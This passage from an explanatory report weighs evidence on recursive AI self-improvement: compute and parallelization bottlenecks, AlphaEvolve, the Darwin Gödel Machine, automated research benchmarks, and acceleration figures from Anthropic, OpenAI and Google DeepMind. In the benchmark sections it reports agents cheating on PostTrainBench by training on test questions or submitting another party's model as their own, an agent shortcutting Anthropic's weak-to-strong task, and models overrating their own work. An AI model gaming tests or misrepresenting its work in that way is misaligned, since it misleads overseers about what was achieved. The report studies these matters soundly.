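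A better argument against strongly negative values of ρ is that the formula treats both inputs alike, so a shortage of researchers can stop extra compute from helping, just as a shortage of compute can stop extra researchers from helping. Suppose compute per researcher has grown 10,000-fold since a time when the two mattered equally. With ρ at −0.4, doubling compute again would speed up research by less than 2%, and companies would have little reason to spend as much on it as they do. But this argument does not work against the version that counts large experiments, because their number has not grown nearly as fast as compute.

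The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments. Davidson puts the chance of at least five orders of magnitude of software progress in under a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives a similar event a chance of about 15%. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, Whitfill and Cunningham conclude that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that nobody can rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

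### Limits on working in parallel

A company with unlimited chips would still be limited by how much of its research can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm are no better than one team. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

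A project that needs 50 week-long experiments, each designed around the result of the one before, will take almost a year however many researchers are available. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only faster chips or a quicker method can shorten each one. In this respect, the argument supports better hardware over more hardware.

Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever helps researchers work at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to use them together. If that ability improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models of an intelligence explosion still hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may speed up growth without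 making it accelerate indefinitely.

The effect on timing can be large. In the earlier example with r = 1.39, each doubling of software quality doubled the number of AI researchers, and nine doublings took 17 months. If each doubling instead raised the number who can usefully work at once by only 74%, the nine doublings would take about 30 months. If the number rose by only 65%, progress would not accelerate at all, even though r would still be 1.39.

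AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because they can share code and notes instantly and a new copy needs no training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when AIs replace human researchers. But copies of one model tend to think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than human ones, but today's AIs are much less varied.

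### Experiments that could settle the question

It is hard to separate the effect of more compute from that of better researchers using company records. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. If researchers with small budgets improved it nearly as much as those with large ones, compute would be less of a bottleneck than many people think.

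Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute at random, but note that this would be expensive with human researchers. Using AI labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the labour is probably too small a change to reveal much, however. In the production function with equal weights, it speeds up research by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 47% if ρ is 0.61, a difference few managers could detect. With a hundred times the labour, research would be 3.9 times as fast at the lower value and 35 times as fast at the higher one, but a test of that size is practical only with AI labour.

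Trammell proposes a similar test of parallel work. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each team achieved in a fixed time. Because the time is short, the growing difficulty of finding ideas should matter less, and the results would show the team size at which additional agents begin to repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size can rise.

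Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. They suspect a software explosion is less likely if most progress comes from data, though they acknowledge that AI could improve the data too. A reader of their essay doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and proposed instead studying what prevents AI from automating real research tasks.

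A scaling test would bear most directly on the disagreement between the two estimates of σ. Researchers would collect many improvements that work in small models, apply them to much larger ones and count how many still help. If small tests reliably predicted large results, a laboratory could find most improvements without using many chips. But a convincing test has to include models as large as the largest in existence, which very few organisations have enough compute to train.

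## Experiments with AI systems that do AI research

Several groups have built AI systems that improve AI software on existing chips. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of such improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ).

Here k counts the rounds, X is what is being improved, such as a program, and Φ is feedback, such as test scores. I is the improver, which proposes changes and chooses which to keep. In ordinary optimisation only X changes. Yampolskiy's test requires the improver to get better too, and the loop can compound only if new improvers make larger improvements than the old ones would have.

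### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve develops programs in a way that resembles breeding. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and gives it a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
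2. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes an edit to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail cheaply.
4. The new program and its scores go into the database.

The database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, because an edit to a mediocre program sometimes leads to a better one. In one project, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive edits to a standard search program, which then found a new way to multiply small grids of numbers.

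Google also used the system on its own data centres, where a machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs, which gives each available machine the score

−(c + m + c/m + m/c).

In this formula, c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score usually gets the job. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9. The 16-gigabyte machine scores higher because the job would use the same share of both resources there, so neither is likely to be wasted. Google found that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing power that would otherwise go unused.

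AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that controls how a chip does one kind of calculation. During the training of Gemini, Google's language model, this kernel multiplies large grids of numbers, which it divides into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the block size that made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, whereas engineers usually need months for such work. AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel, which helps run finished models, by 32%. Its simplification of a TPU circuit was less impressive, because software used later in the design process found the same change independently.

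AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the faster kernel completed a loop in which Gemini reduced the computing time needed to train its own successors. The 1% gain was tiny, equal to about three days of ordinary progress if software efficiency triples every year, or less than two days if it rises tenfold. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and estimate that each pass through the loop takes months. Within a run, AlphaEvolve could improve the wording of its own instructions, but the language model, the evaluator and the rest of the search procedure stayed the same.

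One test of AlphaEvolve suggests that the recursive loop could become stronger, because better models found better improvements. The system did worse when it had to rely on a single small language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, had gained nothing from larger models.

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months. Some outside users gained far more than Google had. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made one type of model about four times as fast to train and run. Google's training code probably had less room for improvement because expert engineers had already spent years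 on it.

Similar tools are now widely available. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). An open-source successor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are nearly always impossible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

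They started with a simple coding agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with code that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, their system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

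After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, so all the gains came from the code around it. For example, later agents could replace a few words in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The evolved agent also outperformed the original when both used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% on SWE-bench compared with 19%.

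An agent that changes its own code is doing a programming task, so getting better at programming might also make it better at improving itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their system in which the original agent made all the changes. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is good evidence that it helped to have improved agents make the later changes.

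But the run took two weeks, and its best agent only roughly matched the best open-source agent people had designed for SWE-bench. Nobody knows whether the agents would have kept improving. The starting agent was also deliberately basic, which left many easy improvements to find.

Researchers have since built several successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates agents by how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

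The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a procedure that analyzes an agent's results and generates instructions for what it should change. Its agents cannot edit this procedure, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made it editable in *Hyperagents*. On Polyglot, their system improved about as much as the original had. They also ran it for 100 rounds on two tasks outside programming: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores from five runs. A perfect score for predicting decisions is 1.

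| | Predicting decisions on papers | Training a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Best agent from a fixed improver | 0 | 0.21 |
| Best agent from an editable improver | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The starting agent scored zero on research papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly.

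The team also tested the improvers on a new task. Each improver that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots got 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The original improver's median gain was zero, while the evolved ones made large gains. These had features that help with any task, such as a memory that lasts from round to round and a record of which changes had worked.

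A loop needs this kind of progress to compound, but the test started from a very low level. The original grading agent scored zero because of its format, which gave a large advantage to an improver that had already solved that problem elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement. Their language models and tests stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing which agents to develop.

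### Automated experiments on small language models

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an AI agent the more ordinary research job of improving the training of a small language model. Schmid explains in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the agent could edit only one file of training code and could not change the data or the evaluation. It ran about a dozen short experiments an hour and kept each change that improved the result.

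Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The same changes worked on a somewhat larger model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. At the average rate of improvement since 2019, a gain of that size takes about six weeks. Karpathy had already tuned this code carefully, but the agent found things he had overlooked, including a missing scaling factor.

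The gain did not contribute to further research, because a model at the level of GPT-2 cannot do research. The more capable model that ran the experiments did not change.

A public contest to train a model to match GPT-2 as quickly as possible lets us compare AI agents' research with people's. Contestants have to reach a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) classified these records, four of which, all among the later ones, credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged the ideas in all four to be shallow or moderate, but it judged many recent human ideas the same way. One agent did notice that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

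Shallow ideas can still be very useful. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, which is nearly 90% of the total improvement, counting each doubling equally. So AI agents that never had a deep idea could have contributed most of the improvement. But many of these changes relied on research done elsewhere. For example, one contestant gained 30% by adopting a newly released software library. If everyone did only this kind of work, new libraries would soon run out.

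Prime Intellect, an AI company, found the same weakness when it ran AI agents about 10,000 times on a version of the contest with a fixed model and data. The agents were very good at testing settings and combining known methods, but they had few new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Agents running on Anthropic's Opus model repeatedly stopped working, while OpenAI's Codex sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

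The contest is also somewhat relevant to the compute bottleneck. One human contestant invented Muon, a better way of adjusting a model's numbers during training, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. A discovery made on eight chips can therefore be useful at a much larger scale. But this is one example from 77 records, and there is no list of the small-scale ideas that failed on larger models.

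Progress in the contest has slowed. Contestants had cut the time to about three minutes by January 2025, and took another 14 months to halve it again.

### Tests of research ability

A loop in which AI does the research also needs AI systems that can do a researcher's whole job. In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR compared agents with 61 human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a kernel or predicting the best settings for a large training run. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents progressed quickly and then stalled, while the experts kept learning from their experiments. The models behind these agents are now two years old,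 so the scores are weak evidence of current ability. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Ben Rank and colleagues, gives an agent a more realistic task. The agent has ten hours and one H100 chip to improve a small pretrained language model's performance on a test of mathematics, science, programming or another skill. In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the original developers. This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the developers had far more time and compute, and their versions had to perform well on a wide range of tasks. On a test of using software tools, one agent's model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version.

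Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that someone else had post-trained and submitting it as their own. In a self-improvement loop, this kind of cheating would raise scores each round without making the AI any better at research.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) had the most striking result. The problem was how to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one, which is similar to the problem people would face in supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves. Anthropic scored each method by the share of the gap that it closed:

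(trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5, because it closes half the gap. Human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

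The methods were less successful on other problems. The best one scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on programming, and Anthropic found no statistically significant gain when it tried the method in training a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also looked for shortcuts. Because the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, one agent told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. People had chosen the problem and the score, and had given each copy a different starting idea. Without these ideas, the copies soon settled on similar approaches and made less progress, as Trammell's argument about parallel research would predict.

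AI systems do worse when no program can grade the work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

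The models also ranked their own work above better work by people. This is a serious weakness because self-improvement requires choosing which changes to keep. A computer can make that choice when the goal is a faster kernel, but choosing a research direction takes good judgement. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

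### Why the loops level off

These experiments show that AI can improve AI without better hardware, by making its software faster and more capable. The gains at Google were small, saving 0.7% of its computing power and cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score while using the same language model.

Whether such gains can keep growing is much less certain, because nearly all these systems worked on goals that a computer could check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with such goals, such as running models more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which take a lot of computing to test. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test each candidate, so a thousand candidates would take 100,000 hours. No company could test a thousand designs that way if each needed a three-month training run on a whole data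 centre.

Goals that can be checked quickly often have low ceilings too, as in Cunningham and colleagues' example of a program that can only double in speed. Suppose a kernel runs at 50% of its maximum possible speed and AI makes it 23% faster in each round, the gain AlphaEvolve achieved. After three rounds, the kernel runs at 93% of its maximum speed, so a fourth 23% gain is impossible, however good the AI has become.

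The effect on the whole process is even more limited. A 23% speed-up reduces a kernel's running time by about 19%. If this cut Gemini's training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total, so eliminating its running time entirely would cut training time by only about 5%.

More generally, Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary steps whose compute requirements add up. Suppose each step takes 50 units of compute and AI can improve only one of them, halving the compute it needs each round. The total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.25, so the savings per round shrink from 25% to 17% and then 10%. The AI is improving its step at the same rate, but the other step now accounts for most of the total.

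A loop can get around this by moving on to other parts. Contestants in the speed-training contest first changed the model's design, then worked on attention and on dividing the work between chips, and later turned to optimisers and kernels. Some kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. One loop levelling off is therefore weak evidence that all software progress would level off.

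The fixed language model is another reason to expect these loops to level off. An agent can add tools and instructions to a model, but eventually the model's own ability limits how much these help. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code that trains its language model, but leave this for later work because it needs so much compute.

### An experiment that would show compounding

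To find out whether gains compound across generations, researchers would have to let each model do the research for its successor while the stock of chips stayed the same. A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. Model A gets a fixed amount of time and compute to improve a training method. Researchers use the result to train model B, with the same amount of compute that they used to train A.
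2. Two teams of AI agents start from this improved method, with equal budgets. One team runs on model B and the other still runs on model A.
3. The team on model B trains a successor, model C, and switches to it for the next round. The other team continues with A, and both repeat the process for several rounds.

A single team's gains might shrink because the easy ideas had run out, even if its researchers were improving. Experimenters can measure how quickly ideas get harder to find by running a second team that keeps the same researcher. To keep the comparison fair after the first round, they should also give the old and new models the same starting point each time and measure how much each improves it.

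Suppose the team that keeps model A gains 20%, 15% and 11% in three rounds. If the team with new models gains 20%, 18% and 16%, self-improvement is helping, but progress is still slowing. If that team gains 20%, 24% and 29%, progress is accelerating without new chips. The final tests would have to be secret and varied, since agents might otherwise train for them. The experiment would also need several rounds to rule out a single lucky discovery.

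A full experiment, in which each model builds its successor, would be very expensive because models good enough to do research are costly to train. A cheaper version could use the *PostTrainBench* task, with each model post-training the next, but the gains from post-training alone might soon run out. The leading AI companies come closest to running the full experiment, since their models already help to build the next ones. But the companies also add chips, data and staff between generations, which makes it hard to tell how much of each gain came from the AI.

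## Reports from AI companies and surveys of researchers

The leading AI companies already use each generation of models to help build the next. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how much the models contribute. Some measure code, others measure completed research tasks, and a few measure how fast the company's models are improving. An intelligence explosion would have to appear in the speed of improvement, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

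### Code, tasks and progress

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. If AI could instantly write 100% of the code, the researcher would complete only twice as many projects. The company's progress may speed up by less than that, because the extra projects need more chips for experiments and usually test worse ideas than the ones the researcher would have tried anyway.

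Completed tasks are a closer measure of research than lines of code, but they can mislead too. If a project consists of four tasks in a row and an AI agent has a 46% chance of completing each one, the agent will finish the whole project unaided less than 5% of the time.

Progress can also speed up without any automation. The acceleration of about 90% that Epoch AI links to reasoning models began in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. AI agents can therefore hardly have caused it.

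### Anthropic

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025, but over 80% of it by May 2026. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a researcher there, calculated how much this could raise researchers' productivity. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and now produce M times as much code, then under a standard production function they become M^β times as productive. With β = 0.5 and M = 8, that is about 2.8 times. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

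This assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, M is really 4 and productivity has only doubled. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. A commenter on Kwa's LessWrong post described a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Such a team would write far more code without making faster progress.

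Anthropic's other main figure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If it had kept growing by the same factor each month, it would have reached 100% in October, so the growth must slow, and the remaining work is probably harder to automate. If AI did its 26% in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, the work overall would go only about 35% faster. The gain could be smaller still, because some of the 26% may be work that nobody would have done without AI.

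Claude also seems to be getting better at judgement. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether Anthropic's models are improving faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, chips, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times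 as fast.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

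The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and a lasting acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. This share matters to the hardware question because Anthropic could also have sped up just by using more chips. But METR calls the guess very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

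The removed material includes analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This conclusion would be important evidence against a compute bottleneck at the present scale of automation, but the public cannot tell how METR reached it. It would be weaker evidence about a later stage, when AI labour might have grown a thousandfold and the supply of chips much less.

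Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. In its filing for the sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy sets this threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

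Crossing such a threshold also brings unwelcome scrutiny, so a company may prefer to report a figure just below it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

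METR took no payment for the investigation, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR needs the cooperation of AI companies to do such work.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

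Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed on 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These failures matter for a software loop because improving this code is one of the most direct ways to run more AI researchers on the same chips. AlphaEvolve has improved small pieces of it, but working on a whole system is evidently much harder.

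These success rates have weaknesses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, explains that the company used an AI agent to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate rises if they learn what agents are good at, even when the agents do not improve, and it can fall while agents are getting better if researchers start to delegate harder work. On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention.

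Agents now do a lot of work at OpenAI. Before June 2026, they ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended them to work on other improvements. But high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

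Part of this growth came from moving chips to a new use. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing at that rate. After such a shift, a company can get more AI labour only by making its software more efficient, adding chips or taking chips from its other work.

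OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had acquired many more chips since it began counting in January 2025, so its figures do not show how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI says that compute may become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

An episode in August supports this. OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra class of models for security reasons, and the number of chips used for training experiments on those models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers almost immediately moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. They evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, as one would expect if compute were scarce. The episode does not show how valuable those waiting experiments were.

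### Google DeepMind

According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

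A month later its new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had a different emphasis and called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains. That explanation is more flattering to the company than a larger supply of chips. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), whose title asks why Gemini is suddenly doing well again, reports that in August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading AI laboratory.

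Both statements can be true. Because ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep progress steady. If AI now supplies the growth in effort that once came from hiring, it can be a major cause of progress without making progress faster. But if the pace stayed the same at Google while it doubled at Anthropic, either similar tools have very different effects at the two companies or the companies are measuring different things. Both indexes are internal, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

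### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A company could double its pace with the help of AI and still need a growing supply of staff and chips to maintain it. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in such inputs. To find out whether AI has reached that point, they follow an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms raise a model's score on Epoch AI's index, a better model makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

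r × x × 6.5 > 1.

Here x is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e. With r at 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the condition becomes

x > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15.

To meet the condition, each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

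To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at that time. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

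4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or about 9% a point.

At that level, the strength of the whole loop is (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5, or about 0.56. One improvement leads to another about 56% as large, which leads to one about 32% as large, and so on. These add up to about 2.3 times the first improvement. So a loop well below the threshold could still more than double the progress that people and chips would produce without it. Even if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, it does not show that the company has crossed the threshold. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds.

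The 9% depends heavily on the fourfold gain that engineers reported. The table shows how the result changes with other values and how high r would have to be for the acceleration to sustain itself.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | r needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 |
| 8 times | 14% | 1.2 |

The first two rows correspond to the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR (2026). The survey asked how much more value they were creating, since AI often speeds up tasks that matter little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data much faster than before, even though it benefits the project little.

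People are poor judges of such gains. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of problems such as its sample size, its framing and how it divided up the answers.

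Making researchers faster also speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. Anthropic claimed that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that they would need to work about eight times as fast.

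If progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, these figures imply exponents of about 0.19, 0.43 and 0.33. A true fourfold gain for researchers would then make progress 1.3, 1.8 or 1.6 times as fast, well short of the fourfold gain behind the 9%.

However, the 9% is an average, and later models have probably helped more than earlier ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

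The 15% threshold is no more certain. It is inversely proportional to r, so if r were 0.5, the threshold would be about 31%. The 6.5 is based on how training compute affects the index, and it assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute, which is not true of improvements whose benefit depends on scale. Research effort may also be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, because companies now devote many more chips to coding agents. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match, this would lower r and raise the threshold.

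Chan and colleagues also judge that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their judgment is not independent support, because it relies on the same calculation. Several of them also work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

### What AI researchers expect

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. This automation would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because progress could still slow down afterwards if r were below 1 or if experiments needed more chips.

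Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 and published the results in 2026. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but those at universities had more doubts about explosive growth. Company researchers may be better informed, since they work with unreleased models. But they also profit if people believe in rapid progress, and people who expect it are more likely to join an AI company.

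METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) how likely it was that growth in "effective compute" would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the question does not separate hardware from software. The threshold is also high. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and growth three times as fast would be 1,728-fold (12³) a year. If compute still grew fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 432-fold a year.

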